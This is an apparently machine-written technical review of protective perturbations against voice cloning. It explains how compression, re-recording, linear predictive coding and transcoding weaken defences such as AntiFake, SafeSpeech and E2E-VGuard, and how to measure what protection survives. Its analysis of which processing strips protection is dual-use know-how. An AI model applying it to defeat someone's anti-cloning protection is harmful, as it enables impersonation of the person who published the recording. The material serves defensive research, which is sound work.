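# Survival of protective voice perturbations under compression, re-recording and speech enhancement

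## What a protective perturbation does and how its survival is measured

A protective perturbation is a small signal that someone adds to a speech recording before publishing it, so that voice cloning from the recording fails. Listeners should still hear the same speaker saying the same words, but a cloning system should produce a stranger's voice or something too garbled to use. The technique grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes so slight that a person hardly notices them but a neural network gets the inputs wrong. Unlike most adversarial examples, protective perturbations are made by the potential victim rather than an attacker.

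Published recordings rarely stay unchanged. Platforms compress and resample them, people play them aloud and re-record them on phones, and editors run noise reduction over them, mostly without knowing that the files are protected. Researchers have also built tools that remove protection on purpose, and some work well, but a recording can also lose its perturbation through ordinary handling. Anything that happens to a protected recording before cloning is called a transformation. All the transformations described here change the waveform, so they can also change the perturbation, which is part of it.

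### How a cloning system uses a recording

In zero-shot cloning, a system copies a voice from a few seconds of speech, the reference recording, without any training on that speaker. *AntiFake* (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023) describes the usual steps. The software resamples the recording to a fixed rate, evens out the volume and trims the silences. It then converts the waveform into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy over time in frequency bands spaced roughly as the ear perceives pitch. A neural network called the speaker encoder processes this chart in short segments, computes a vector for each and merges the vectors into a single speaker embedding, which represents the speaker's voice. A generative model combines this embedding with separately supplied text to produce speech. Voice conversion systems work the same way, except that the words come from another person's recording.

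In this design, the generator receives all its information about the target speaker through one vector, which contains 128 to 1,024 numbers in the encoders that Yu and colleagues worked with. Most protective perturbations act on this vector. If a perturbation moves the vector into a region that belongs to another speaker, the generator produces that speaker's voice, even if the rest of the system works correctly. The system first resamples the audio and normalises its volume, so a perturbation that tolerates no processing would fail even on a pristine copy of the file.

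Cloning systems based on diffusion models, or on language models over compressed audio, often lack such a bottleneck because they hold the speaker's identity in the generation process itself, with no fixed vector to attack (Pal, Juvela and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech*). SeedVC, a voice conversion system, presents a related problem because it takes spectral features from the reference recording as well as an embedding. In *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), two defences that target the embedding failed outright against SeedVC, even though the defender had full knowledge of the model.

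Fine-tuning uses recordings differently. The attacker collects some minutes of the target's speech and continues training an existing synthesis model on it. At each training step the software compares the model's output with the real recording, measures the difference (the loss) and adjusts the model's weights to make it smaller. To interfere with this, the perturbation has to corrupt what the model learns over many steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, took over an approach called unlearnable examples from image classification. It looks for a perturbation that makes the loss small before the model has learned anything, so that training finds little left to correct. In its original form the method solves two nested problems:

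min over θ of E [ min over d of L( f_θ(x + d), y ) ]

where f_θ is a model with weights θ, x is a training example, y is its correct label, d is the perturbation and L is the loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training. The inner one gives the perturbation the first chance to reduce the error. When Zhang and colleagues let the perturbation alone reduce the spectrogram loss of a speech model, the loss fell from 98.8 to 16.7 within 100 passes, most of it in the first 40.

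### The defender's problem

Call the original recording x and the perturbation d. The defender publishes

x' = x + d, with |d_i| ≤ ε for every sample i.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the defender allows in any single sample of the waveform. Fan and colleagues write the defender's aims as conditions on a cloning model M. A human listener should assign x' to the same speaker as x. Neither the listener nor a speaker verification system, which is software that decides whether a voice belongs to a given person, should assign the clone M(x') to that speaker. If x' goes through a transformation T first, the attacker clones from T(x'), and the conditions on the clone have to hold for M(T(x')).

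The defender does not know M. The usual substitute is a surrogate model, a cloning system or speaker encoder that the defender can run and differentiate. With it the defender defines a loss that is low when protection is strong. For an embedding attack, this can be the distance between the embedding of x + d and the embedding of some chosen other speaker. The defender then repeats a step of this form, in which ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation:

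d ← clip( d − η · sign(∇L(x + d)), −ε, ε )

For each sample, the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss. The step moves the sample by a small fixed amount η in the direction that reduces the loss, then clips it if it exceeds the budget ε. SafeSpeech uses ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314 when the waveform runs from −1 to 1. Suppose η = 0.001. If one sample of d is 0.0310 and its gradient is negative, the step raises it to 0.0320 and clipping returns it to 0.0314. If the next sample is −0.0042 and its gradient is positive, the step lowers it to −0.0052. Each step changes all the samples together, which means 16,000 values for one second of speech at 16 kHz. As printed, the SafeSpeech algorithm has no step size. Taken literally, it would set every sample to the positive or negative limit at each step. Yu and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations of their own optimisation per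 recording, which took a little over three minutes on a single graphics card.

This loop does not account for what happens to the recording afterwards. It searches for the pattern that most changes the surrogate's output with the least change to the audio, and that pattern may well depend on exact sample values or faint high frequencies. Unless the defender includes the later transformations in the loss, the perturbation survives them only by chance.

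### Four defences that researchers keep testing

AttackVC, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2021, is the oldest of these methods. Its standard variant pushes the recording's speaker embedding towards another person's, by default that of a randomly chosen speaker of the opposite sex. It works on one known cloning model at a time.

VoiceGuard, by Li and colleagues (2023), computes the perturbation directly on the waveform. It uses a psychoacoustic model, which describes the sounds people can and cannot hear, to keep the perturbation hard to hear. Like AttackVC, it needs access to the model it defends against.

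AntiFake is designed to work without that access. Yu and colleagues optimise one perturbation against four speaker encoders at once, reasoning that if it misleads all four it will probably mislead a fifth. The threshold-based version requires the embedding to move a set distance from the original, while the target-based version moves it towards the embedding of another real speaker, which tends to keep the resulting clone natural. Neither version pushes the embedding as far as it will go, because extreme embeddings produce silence or whistling, which an attacker would notice. The optimisation gives more weight to segments of the recording whose embeddings have moved least so far, since a single such segment can otherwise pull the merged embedding back.

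AntiFake protects against more cloning systems when it uses four encoders instead of one. With only the encoder from YourTTS, a text-to-speech system, it stopped 100% of the YourTTS clones that had passed verification without protection, but none of those from SV2TTS or TorToise and 13.6% of those from the commercial service ElevenLabs. With all four encoders, it stopped at least 97.7% from each of the five systems tested, including ElevenLabs, whose workings Yu and colleagues did not know. Fan and colleagues later got much weaker results on other unseen systems, with about four in ten OpenVoice clones still passing as the real speaker. The two teams used different cloning systems and verifiers, so their figures don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that protection transfers to unknown models less dependably than the 97.7% figure implies.

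SafeSpeech, by Zhang and colleagues, is designed to counter voice cloning by fine-tuning. Its main variant, SPEC (Speech PErturbative Concealment), combines the unlearnable-example loss with a term that pushes the model's output towards random noise, so that a model trained on the protected speech produces something close to hiss. Two more terms limit the audible difference from the original. The surrogate is BERT-VITS2, a text-to-speech model with a language model attached. SPEC also works against zero-shot cloning. With the F5-TTS system, the similarity between clone and speaker fell from 0.885 to 0.094, on a scale where 1 means the same voice.

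The defences differ in how much they were tested against processing when they first appeared. A table of ten defences by Pal and colleagues lists no transformations for AttackVC, AntiFake or a method by Gao and colleagues. The AntiFake entry is a mistake, since the original paper reports four.

### What the scores mean

Speaker similarity (SIM) is the cosine similarity between two speaker embeddings a and b:

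SIM = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Speaker similarity (SIM) runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means the voices are more alike. Zhang and colleagues compute it between the clone and real speech with the ECAPA-TDNN encoder, and count a voice as successfully cloned when SIM exceeds 0.25. This threshold is specific to the encoder, which gives recordings of different people scores close to zero. By this rule, SPEC does not quite defeat the zero-shot system FishSpeech, whose clones from protected speech reach a SIM of 0.301.

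Speaker verification accuracy (SVA) is the share of cloned samples that a verification system accepts as the real speaker, so a low SVA means good protection. Fan and colleagues report it for two verifiers. The first uses x-vectors and the default threshold of 0.25. They cite ECAPA-TDNN for it, the same network used in the SafeSpeech evaluation, so the 0.25 thresholds in the two studies are roughly comparable. The second uses d-vectors, an older kind of embedding, and has no default, so they set the threshold at 0.697, where the verifier wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the real speaker. On their data, such errors occur at rates of 1.8% for the x-vector verifier and 1.6% for the d-vector verifier. A cosine similarity of 0.5 would pass the x-vector verifier but fail the d-vector one, so raw similarities are not comparable across encoders.

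Yu and colleagues start from clones that passed verification before protection and report the share that no longer pass, so a higher protection rate means stronger protection. On such a set, a protection rate of 98.5% corresponds to an SVA of 0.015.

Word error rate (WER) measures whether the clone is intelligible. A speech recogniser transcribes it, and WER is the number of words wrong, missing or added, divided by the number of words in the true text. Zhang and colleagues use the medium-sized version of the recogniser Whisper. The zero point needs some care. Whisper already gets 15.8% of words wrong on the real recordings in one of their test sets, and 24.0% on clones from unprotected speech. At the other end WER can go above 100%, because the recogniser may hear words in noise that are not there. (They also report mel-cepstral distortion, a distance between the spectral shapes of real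 and cloned speech, which mostly moves along with WER.)

These scores can disagree. SVA changes only when a clone's SIM crosses the threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, SVA stays the same if every clone drops from a SIM of 0.80 to 0.30, but falls from 1 to 0 if every clone drops from 0.26 to 0.24. SIM is a poor measure of identity once the clone is hiss, because hiss resembles nobody. Automatic verifiers and human listeners also disagree. In a study by Yu and colleagues, human raters gave the few protected clones that still passed one of the verifiers 4.76 out of 5 for unlikeness to the speaker. The verifier had wrongly accepted these clones, so its score alone would have counted them as failures of protection.

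### How two evaluations are set up

Much of the evidence on survival comes from the SafeSpeech and De-AntiFake papers, and their designs limit what their numbers can show.

Zhang and colleagues use two sets of recordings. One has 134 clips from a single female speaker in LibriTTS, a corpus of audiobook speech, with an average length of 4.5 seconds. The other has 1,800 clips from the 18 speakers of CMU ARCTIC. They train on 80% of each set and test on the rest. Five models undergo fine-tuning (BERT-VITS2, StyleTTS 2, MB-iSTFT-VITS, VITS and GlowTTS), and five more clone zero-shot (TorToise, XTTS, OpenVoice, FishSpeech and F5-TTS). The results for BERT-VITS2 on the single speaker, before any transformation, look like this:

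| Training recordings | WER of clones (%) | SIM of clones |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.0 | 0.604 |
| With random noise | 27.7 | 0.472 |
| AttackVC | 31.1 | 0.525 |
| AntiFake | 49.0 | 0.254 |
| SPEC | 99.6 | 0.204 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that perturbations against the speaker embedding cannot withstand fine-tuning. Their figures support this for AttackVC but not really for AntiFake, which brings SIM to 0.254 here and below the 0.25 threshold on all four other fine-tuned models. However, AntiFake does not make the clones as unintelligible as SPEC does.

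The starting scores in the tests with transformations are identical to those in the SPEC row above, which means these tests cover only one speaker, one cloning model and roughly 27 test clips. The cloning model, BERT-VITS2, is also the surrogate on which the defenders computed the perturbation. The tests therefore measure whether a perturbation survives processing in the case most favourable to the defender, where the attacker uses exactly the model the defender prepared for.

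Fan and colleagues studied zero-shot cloning with more speakers. They used 25 speakers from LibriSpeech (another audiobook corpus), with five sentences each. They cloned the voices with three text-to-speech systems (YourTTS, SV2TTS and TorToise) and three voice-conversion systems (DiffVC, OpenVoice V2 and SeedVC). This produced 750 clones from clean speech, and they kept the 739 that at least one verifier accepted. They then protected the recordings with AttackVC, VoiceGuard and AntiFake and cloned them again. They assumed that the defender knows the cloning model, except when testing AntiFake against OpenVoice and SeedVC, whose encoders are not among AntiFake's four.

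For AttackVC and VoiceGuard they also tuned the strength separately for each cloning model until SVA fell below 20%. This tuning makes both defences look strong at the outset, and a difference in how well they survive may reflect how much perturbation each needed to reach that threshold. AntiFake ran with its default settings, so its starting point varies. Under 6% of clones pass on the four systems that its encoders cover, but between 33% and 46% pass on OpenVoice and SeedVC. The result for each combination of defence and cloning system is based on at most 125 clips. For a pass rate near 0.4 this gives a standard error of about 0.04, and more in practice because the clips come from only 25 people, so changes of a few hundredths are too small to interpret.

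### When a failed clone is no sign of protection

If cloning from a protected recording still fails after a transformation, the perturbation may have survived, or the transformation may have damaged the voice so much that cloning would fail even without the perturbation. The score is the same in both cases.

Fan and colleagues' appendix contains a clear example. When OpenVoice clones AntiFake-protected speech, the x-vector verifier accepts 43.3% of the clones and the d-vector verifier accepts 40.5%, so the protection is fairly weak to begin with. The researchers then put the protected recordings through linear predictive coding, a long-established speech-coding method that predicts each sample from the ones just before it and keeps a compact description of the result. Acceptance fell to 3.3% and 10.6%. For SeedVC clones, it fell from 33.1% and 45.5% to 3.3% and 10.5%. It is much more likely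 that the coded speech no longer carries enough of the speaker's voice than that coding strengthened AntiFake's protection. It is hard to see how coding could do that, since the coder has no information about the perturbation or OpenVoice, and there is no reason why rough processing should sharpen a pattern that was not optimised for this cloning system.

The same operation can also remove protection. On recordings protected with AttackVC, linear predictive coding raised the x-vector verifier's acceptance of YourTTS clones from 0.108 to 0.328. Both effects presumably occur every time, in opposite directions, and the score measures only their net effect.

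Yu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested AntiFake against four transformations. Frequency filtering weakened the protection most, which they attribute to the filter removing more of the perturbation than the others did. Yet none of the clones made from the filtered speech passed verification. When they listened, they found that the filter had altered the speech itself and that the clones sounded blurred and unnatural. They conclude, reasonably, that such clones are less dangerous. But this protection comes from the filter, which would protect an unperturbed recording just as well. It would also be lost if someone applied a gentler filter or trained a cloning system that handles muffled speech better.

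Zhang and colleagues attribute part of SafeSpeech's robustness to the fact that operations such as MP3 compression and speed changes degrade the speech, and worse input gives worse clones. That is true, but it also applies to speech without SafeSpeech. Zhang and colleagues compare the scores after each operation with those for unprocessed clean speech, so their figures cannot separate the effect of the perturbation from that of the operation. Fan and colleagues' tables also omit processed clean speech.

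### Recovered share

A single number for how much protection a transformation undoes is the recovered share:

recovered share = (score after transformation − protected score) / (clean score − protected score)

The score can be SIM, SVA or any other measure of cloning success. A result of 0 means that the transformation did not improve cloning, and 1 means that cloning works as well as it would without the perturbation. The formula also works for WER, where a high value is bad for the attacker, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

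Most papers report the score for clean speech only when it is unprocessed, but an attacker with a compressed file could not reach that score even if the speech were unprotected. The fair comparison is with clean speech that has undergone the same transformation.

A second control is random noise, because any added noise makes cloning somewhat worse, even if it isn't optimised. In the SafeSpeech results above, random noise lowered SIM from 0.604 to 0.472, a third of the drop that SPEC achieves. This share varies with the budget. In separate runs, it was about an eighth with half the budget and more than a third with double the budget. The control matters for measuring survival because a transformation can scramble the optimised pattern without removing its energy. The ordinary noise that remains still lowers the score a little, which looks like partial survival of the perturbation.

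The noise has to match the perturbation, at least in level. To find out which voice features matter for protection, Yu and colleagues built such a control by shuffling the order of the perturbation while keeping its magnitudes. This produced recordings with comparable noise but no protection. Their code also includes a script that adds random noise of the same distribution, and they report that this noise was less effective than the optimised perturbation. For studying transformations, noise with the same spectrum as the perturbation would be a better control than either. Shuffling individual samples spreads their energy evenly across all frequencies, whereas a codec or a filter treats frequencies very unequally.

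An example with invented numbers shows how much the controls can change the answer. The scores are pass rates at a verifier, and the transformation is a low-quality codec.

| Reference recording | Without the codec | After the codec |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Clean with random noise | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Protected | 0.20 | 0.35 |

With the unprocessed clean score, the recovered share is (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.25, so three quarters of the protection seems to have survived. With the proper clean score, the share is (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.50, so the codec has given the attacker half of what anyone could still get from a recording in that state.

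Comparison with the noise row lowers the survival estimate further. Before the codec, the protected recording scored 0.50 below a recording with equally loud random noise, and the optimised pattern accounts for that difference. After the codec, the difference is 0.42 − 0.35 = 0.07, so only 14% of the pattern's own effect is left. Most of the apparent protection now comes from codec damage and plain noise.

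The ratio becomes unreliable when a transformation damages the voice so badly that processed clean speech scores about as low as the protected recording did before processing, because the denominator then approaches zero. Linear predictive coding with OpenVoice may be such a case. The numerator is 0.033 − 0.433 = −0.40, and the share is negative when calculated against unprocessed clean speech, which is a sign of damage. In such cases, it is better to compare processed protected speech directly with processed clean speech. If both fail equally often, the perturbation adds no protection.

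If a paper omits the control, its numbers can still give a lower bound on the recovered share, provided that cloning improved after the transformation. Processing seldom makes clean speech easier to clone, so the processed clean score will normally be lower than the unprocessed one, and the true recovered share higher than the naive figure. Pass rates give a bound even without a clean score, because they cannot exceed 1. For AttackVC and YourTTS, the share that linear predictive coding recovered is at least (0.328 − 0.108) / (1 − 0.108), or about a quarter.

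## Lossy codecs and platform transcoding

Most published speech passes through a lossy codec at least once. A codec consists of an encoder, which shrinks the audio, and a decoder, which turns the result back into a waveform. With a lossy codec, the output waveform differs from the original. MP3 and its successor AAC save much of their space by discarding detail that people cannot hear. In published tests, compression damages protective perturbations less than one would expect, given that defenders try to make them inaudible too. The way encoders round numbers explains a good part of the difference.

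### Inside an MP3 or AAC encoder

An MP3 encoder processes audio in blocks of 576 samples, about 13 milliseconds at the common rate of 44.1 kHz. A bank of filters splits each block into 32 frequency bands, and a second transform splits each of those into 18 narrower ones. The result is 576 coefficients, each describing the sound in a band about 38 Hz wide. AAC uses a single transform that produces 1,024 coefficients. These steps lose practically nothing, so reversing them would return the original waveform.

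The encoder also estimates the masking threshold, the level below which a sound is inaudible because a louder sound is near it in time or frequency. *VocalCrypt* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes this calculation, which its defence borrows from audio coding. The calculation divides the range from 20 Hz to 22.05 kHz into 25 critical bands. The ear has trouble telling two tones apart when they fall within the same band. The bands are about 100 Hz wide at the lowest frequencies and get wider as frequency rises. The calculation adds up the energy in each band and spreads some of it to the neighbouring bands, because a loud sound also hides quieter ones slightly above and below it in frequency. It then corrects for whether the sound is more like a tone or more like noise, because noise masks other sounds better. *VocalCrypt* cites estimates that 30% to 70% of an audio signal lies below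 the threshold.

The big saving comes next, when the encoder rounds each coefficient to a multiple of some step size Δ. (MP3 and AAC actually use larger steps for larger coefficients, which makes no difference to the argument here.) The rounding error falls evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, so its average power is Δ²/12. To keep the error inaudible in a band where the masking threshold has power θ, the encoder needs

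Δ²/12 ≤ θ, or Δ ≤ √(12θ).

Halving the step takes one more bit per coefficient and lowers the error by 6 decibels (dB). As a rule of thumb, a band where the speech is 30 dB above the threshold needs about five bits per coefficient, and a band where it is 6 dB above needs one. A band entirely below the threshold needs none, and the encoder can set all its coefficients to zero.

The bitrate limits how many bits the encoder can use for each block. At 128 kbit/s and 44.1 kHz, each block of 576 coefficients gets about 1,670 bits, or 2.9 per coefficient. At 32 kbit/s it gets 0.7 per coefficient. A typical MP3 encoder looks for step sizes with two nested loops. The inner loop makes all the steps coarser until the block fits in the available bits. The outer loop compares the error in each band with the threshold and refines the steps in bands where the error is too large. At low bitrates, often no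 step sizes meet both conditions, so the error rises above the threshold and listeners hear a watery or metallic sound. A final lossless stage gives short codes to common values and long codes to rare ones.

Encoders also drop the highest frequencies when the bitrate is limited, because these take many bits to encode and add little to what people hear. The cutoff is often near 16 kHz at 128 kbit/s and much lower at 32 kbit/s. A cutoff at 16 kHz hardly affects voice cloning. A cloning system that resamples its input to 16,000 samples per second discards everything above 8 kHz, so it loses useful information only if the encoder's cutoff is below 8 kHz.

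### What rounding does to a perturbation

Some defenders use the same threshold to hide the perturbation. Zhang, Wang, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *E2E-VGuard*, include this term in their loss (Zhisheng Zhang, the first author, also led the work on SafeSpeech):

L_psy = (1/F) Σ_f max( 0, p_d(f) − θ_x(f) )

Here p_d(f) is the level of the perturbation at frequency f, θ_x(f) is the masking threshold of the original speech, and F is the number of frequencies. The term is zero wherever the perturbation stays below the threshold, so the optimiser can raise the perturbation up to the threshold without increasing this term.

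The encoder also keeps its rounding error below the masking threshold. If it picks the largest rounding step, Δ, that keeps the error inaudible, a perturbation exactly at the threshold has the same power as the error, Δ²/12. The perturbation's typical size is then Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ. Rounded on its own, a value that small becomes zero, and the encoder uses no bits for it.

But the encoder never rounds the perturbation on its own. It rounds the sum of speech and perturbation. Take a step of 10, a perturbation of 2, and five speech coefficients that happen to fall at different places within a step:

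| Speech coefficient | Rounded | With the perturbation | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 | 20 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 22.5 | 20 | 24.5 | 20 |
| 24.5 | 20 | 26.5 | 30 |
| 26.5 | 30 | 28.5 | 30 |
| 28.5 | 30 | 30.5 | 30 |

Four of the five values round to the same number with or without the perturbation, and the third changes by a whole step of 10. The average change is 10/5 = 2, which is the size of the perturbation. Rounding has made the perturbation very noisy but has not removed it on average. Audio engineers use the same effect when they add a little noise, called dither, to a quiet signal before rounding it, and here the speech acts as the dither.

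The perturbation is permanently lost in bands where the speech itself is too weak. If the speech coefficients are 1, −2, 3 and 0.5, adding a perturbation of 1.5 to each gives 2.5, −0.5, 4.5 and 2, all of which the codec rounds to zero. Such bands are common at high frequencies during vowels, in pauses, and across much of the spectrum at very low bitrates.

Whether the noisy remainder still works depends on how the cloning model adds it up. For a small change the model's response is roughly linear, so a perturbation d changes some output by Σ g_i d_i, where g_i is the gradient for coefficient i. If every d_i has size a and the sign that helps the defender, all the terms point the same way and the sum grows in proportion to the number of coefficients N. Rounding errors of typical size σ have no preferred direction, and their sum grows only with √N. The ratio of the two is about

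(a/σ) · √N

For one second of speech at 16 kHz, N is 16,000 and √N is about 126. Even a perturbation ten times smaller than the rounding error would then move the output roughly ten times as far as the error does. This figure is only a guide, because real networks are not linear and an optimised perturbation may depend on details that the calculation ignores. Still, it suggests how a perturbation can survive a codec whose noise is louder than the perturbation. Survival depends heavily on how much of the perturbation lies in coefficients where the speech is too strong to be rounded to zero.

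At higher bitrates, the encoder sets fewer coefficients to zero and, with enough bits, can use quantization steps smaller than the perturbation and so reproduce it. Louder perturbations also survive better. *E2E-VGuard* reports that SafeSpeech's perturbation is only 7.6 dB below the speech, compared with 18.5 dB for the untargeted version of E2E-VGuard. The gap may be smaller, since Zhang and colleagues give 17.8 dB for SafeSpeech with its usual limits on audible noise. At 7.6 dB below the speech, much of a perturbation is probably above the masking threshold, so the encoder has to allocate bits to it as it would to any other audible sound.

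AAC has two optional tools that damage a perturbation more than rounding does. With noise substitution, the encoder transmits only the energy of a noise-like band, and the decoder fills the band with fresh random noise. With spectral band replication, a feature of the low-bitrate variant HE-AAC, the decoder rebuilds the upper part of the spectrum from a copy of the lower part and a coarse description of the upper part's energy. Both tools keep the band about as loud as before but remove the optimised pattern in it.

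### Speech codecs and telephone lines

Opus, which many messaging and calling apps use, contains two codecs. For speech at low bitrates it relies on linear prediction, like the older speech coding that Fan and colleagues tested:

s_n = a_1 s_(n−1) + a_2 s_(n−2) + … + a_K s_(n−K) + e_n

The weights a_1 to a_K describe the resonances of the vocal tract over a few hundredths of a second. A second predictor uses the signal from one pitch period earlier to capture the vibration of the vocal cords. The encoder coarsely transmits the remainder e_n, which neither predictor captures. This works well because speech is highly predictable. A protective perturbation need not follow the resonances or pitch of the voice, so a large part of it ends up in the remainder, which is the least accurate part of the encoded signal.

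At higher bitrates, Opus switches to a transform codec related to AAC, either for the whole signal or only for frequencies above 8 kHz. This codec transmits the energy of each band explicitly. When it has no bits left for a band's shape, it can fill the band with noise or a copy of lower frequencies, which again preserves the energy but loses the shape.

Telephone codecs differ in how much of a perturbation they preserve. The standard digital landline takes 8,000 samples per second, passes roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz, and stores each sample in 8 bits, with finer steps for quiet samples than for loud ones. The steps are small enough that a perturbation inside the passband should come through largely intact, while everything outside it is lost. Mobile codecs use a fraction of the landline's bitrate and preserve much less of the exact waveform, even inside the passband. Many of them use linear prediction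 and represent what the prediction misses with whichever signal from a fixed set gives the closest-sounding result.

Whether a perturbation survives therefore depends partly on its frequency range, as VocalCrypt illustrates. Fei and colleagues embed a jamming signal, which they call a pseudo-timbre, to mislead the cloning model about the voice. The signal occupies the seven lowest critical bands, from 20 to 770 Hz, although the paper mentions nine bands at one point. This range suits MP3 because voiced speech has much of its energy there and the encoder seldom sets those coefficients to zero. A landline transmits only the part between 300 and 770 Hz, because the three lowest bands fall outside its passband.

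Defenders have mostly tested MP3. Pal and colleagues' table of ten defences lists MP3 tests for four, one of which also has an AAC test, but it lists no tests with Opus or a telephone codec. The closest substitute for such a test is the linear predictive coding test by Fan and colleagues, in which recovered cloning and damage to the voice are hard to tell apart.

*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 18 open cloning models, tests how well cloned speech holds up in distribution by applying seven conditions to the models' output: MP3 and AAC at 32 and 64 kbit/s, Opus at 16 and 24 kbit/s, and a simulated telephone line. Compression and the narrow telephone band lowered the perceived quality of the clones. A broader test of protection could apply the same conditions to protected reference recordings to show how protection fares under each. However, as Jin and colleagues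 point out, the design does not separate the effect of the codec from that of the bitrate.

### How protected speech fares after compression

The most usable numbers come from SafeSpeech and E2E-VGuard. Both studies compressed the protected recordings, fine-tuned a cloning model on them and scored its output. Zhang and colleagues tested SafeSpeech's main variant, SPEC, with BERT-VITS2. E2E-VGuard used VITS and GPT-SoVITS, a popular fine-tuning tool that combines a language model with a synthesiser. The recovered shares below use clones from uncompressed clean speech as the upper reference point, because neither comparison includes clean speech after MP3 compression.

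| Defence and cloning model | Score | Clean | Protected | Protected, after MP3 | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSpeech, BERT-VITS2 | SIM | 0.604 | 0.204 | 0.261 | 14% |
| SafeSpeech, BERT-VITS2 | WER (%) | 24.0 | 99.6 | 93.5 | 8% |
| E2E-VGuard, VITS | SIM | 0.710 | 0.113 | 0.125 | 2% |
| E2E-VGuard, VITS | WER (%) | 7.8 | 96.7 | 82.4 | 16% |
| E2E-VGuard, GPT-SoVITS | SIM | 0.685 | 0.074 | 0.154 | 13% |
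| E2E-VGuard, GPT-SoVITS | WER (%) | 3.4 | 69.1 | 41.9 | 41% |

For SafeSpeech, MP3 raised mean SIM by 0.057, to 0.261, which was a larger rise than any of the eight other operations in the same comparison produced. The new mean is above the 0.25 threshold for a successful clone, so by a strict reading MP3 defeated the protection, but the evidence is weak. Many clips could still be below the threshold, and the paper gives no pass rate for this test. The scores also vary from run to run. On the same speaker and model, clean recordings have SIM values of 0.604, 0.625 and 0.648 in different parts of the paper, and SPEC has 0.204 in the main comparison and 0.149 in a study of its settings. The gap between the two SPEC scores is about as large as the rise after MP3. Mel-cepstral distortion rose slightly after MP3, from 14.8 to 15.1, so by that measure the clones got a little worse.

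The remaining gap from unprotected speech is much stronger evidence that the protection survives. Clones made from recordings with plain random noise had a SIM of 0.472, compared with 0.261 for the optimised pattern after MP3 compression. If MP3 had no effect on the random-noise control, the optimised pattern lowered SIM by 0.268 more than random noise did before compression and by 0.211 more after it, so almost four fifths of this additional effect survived.

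The missing control could raise the recovered share, but probably not by much. For the share to reach one half, clones from compressed clean speech would have to score only 0.318, about half the score for uncompressed speech. MP3 compression is unlikely to lower the score that far at any ordinary bitrate. LibriTTS is derived from MP3 audiobook files, so its "clean" recordings had already been compressed once and still cloned well.

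GPT-SoVITS is the exception in the table, with 41% of the lost intelligibility restored. The missing control, clones made from compressed clean speech, matters more here, because the share would reach one half if those clones had a WER of 14.7%. The large recovery may be due to the design of E2E-VGuard, which assumes that the attacker has no transcripts and gets them from a speech recogniser before fine-tuning. One part of its loss function causes the recogniser to transcribe the words wrongly, so that the cloning model trains on incorrect text. Another part distorts the output of six feature extractors that capture the sound of the voice.

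When the team left out the part of the perturbation aimed at the recogniser, GPT-SoVITS clones had a WER of 49.1% and a SIM of 0.124. With both parts in place, the scores after MP3 compression were 41.9% and 0.154. These similar results suggest that compression mainly broke the attack on the recogniser, which the team had optimised against a single model, and left most of the attack on the voice intact. This is only a guess from the scores, and it does not explain the VITS results, where leaving out the same part changed WER by less than one point but MP3 lowered it by 14 points.

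Like the SafeSpeech test, these tests favour the defender. The six extractors include one from VITS and one from GPT-SoVITS, so the perturbation targets parts of the models that the team then fine-tuned. Run-to-run variation is also a problem here. In the main results, GPT-SoVITS clones of protected recordings have a SIM of 0.123 instead of 0.074, and with that baseline MP3 recovered about 6% of the similarity instead of 13%.

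The missing bitrate is a more serious gap. Zhang and colleagues do not state one, and the E2E-VGuard results list the operation only as MP3. At 128 kbit/s an MP3 encoder has more than enough bits for a single voice, but at 32 kbit/s it has to set much of the spectrum to zero. Both sets of results may come from high bitrates, where perturbations are more likely to survive, so the figures do not apply to a voice note or a low-bandwidth stream.

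*VoiceCloak* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests a much fainter perturbation, designed to defend against voice conversion with diffusion models. It is limited to 0.002 per sample, about a sixteenth of SafeSpeech's limit, which puts it 33.5 dB below the speech. Before any processing, it cut the share of clones that a speaker verifier accepted from 76.5% to 11.4%. The paper reports, with a graph, that the defence remains effective under four common distortions and clearly better than no defence. Pal and colleagues list MP3 and AAC among the operations tested.

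If that holds at low bitrates, it is striking, because codec noise would often be far louder than the perturbation. But their main measure, the defence success rate, is poorly suited to compressed speech. A defence counts as successful when the clone fails verification and scores below 3.0 for quality. A codec can lower a clone's quality by itself, so some of the successes after compression could be due to the codec.

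Fei and colleagues also report that VocalCrypt withstands compression better than earlier methods. Its embedding technique, quantisation index modulation, gives some reason to expect this. The technique moves each coefficient to the nearest point on one of two interleaved grids of permitted values, chosen according to the information being embedded. If neighbouring points on one grid are a distance D apart, the embedded pattern survives codec errors smaller than D/4, because each coefficient still lies closest to its own point. The margin is small, however, because the grid has to be fine enough to keep the change below the masking threshold, and therefore inaudible, while a codec at a moderate bitrate produces errors close to that same threshold.

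### What happens after an upload

Platforms usually transcode uploaded recordings, which means they decode each file and encode it again in their own formats. Between the two steps, they may mix the channels, resample to a standard rate and adjust the loudness. They often produce several versions at different bitrates to suit different connections, and anyone who downloads the recording gets one of these versions. Many recordings are already compressed when they are uploaded, because phones and editing programs save them that way. If someone reposts the clip elsewhere, the process repeats.

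Loudness normalisation does little harm to a perturbation because it multiplies speech and perturbation by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. Cloning systems also normalise the volume again themselves. The encoder's masking threshold mostly scales with the signal, so the encoder discards about the same parts of the perturbation at any volume. A limiter, which turns down the loudest peaks, changes the shape of the waveform only around those peaks. Resampling affects the perturbation mainly by cutting off high frequencies.

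Repeated encoding matters more. If each pass adds independent rounding error of power σ², k passes add kσ², so the error is 3 dB louder after two passes than after one, and 6 dB louder after four. In the linear estimate above, four passes halve the ratio of the perturbation's effect to the error's. This slow decline can be slower still if a second encoder uses the same codec, step sizes and block boundaries as the first, because the coefficients then already lie on its quantization grid. Such alignment is rare in practice, because an MP3 encoder and decoder together typically delay the audio by around a thousand samples, and platforms change the codec or sampling rate.

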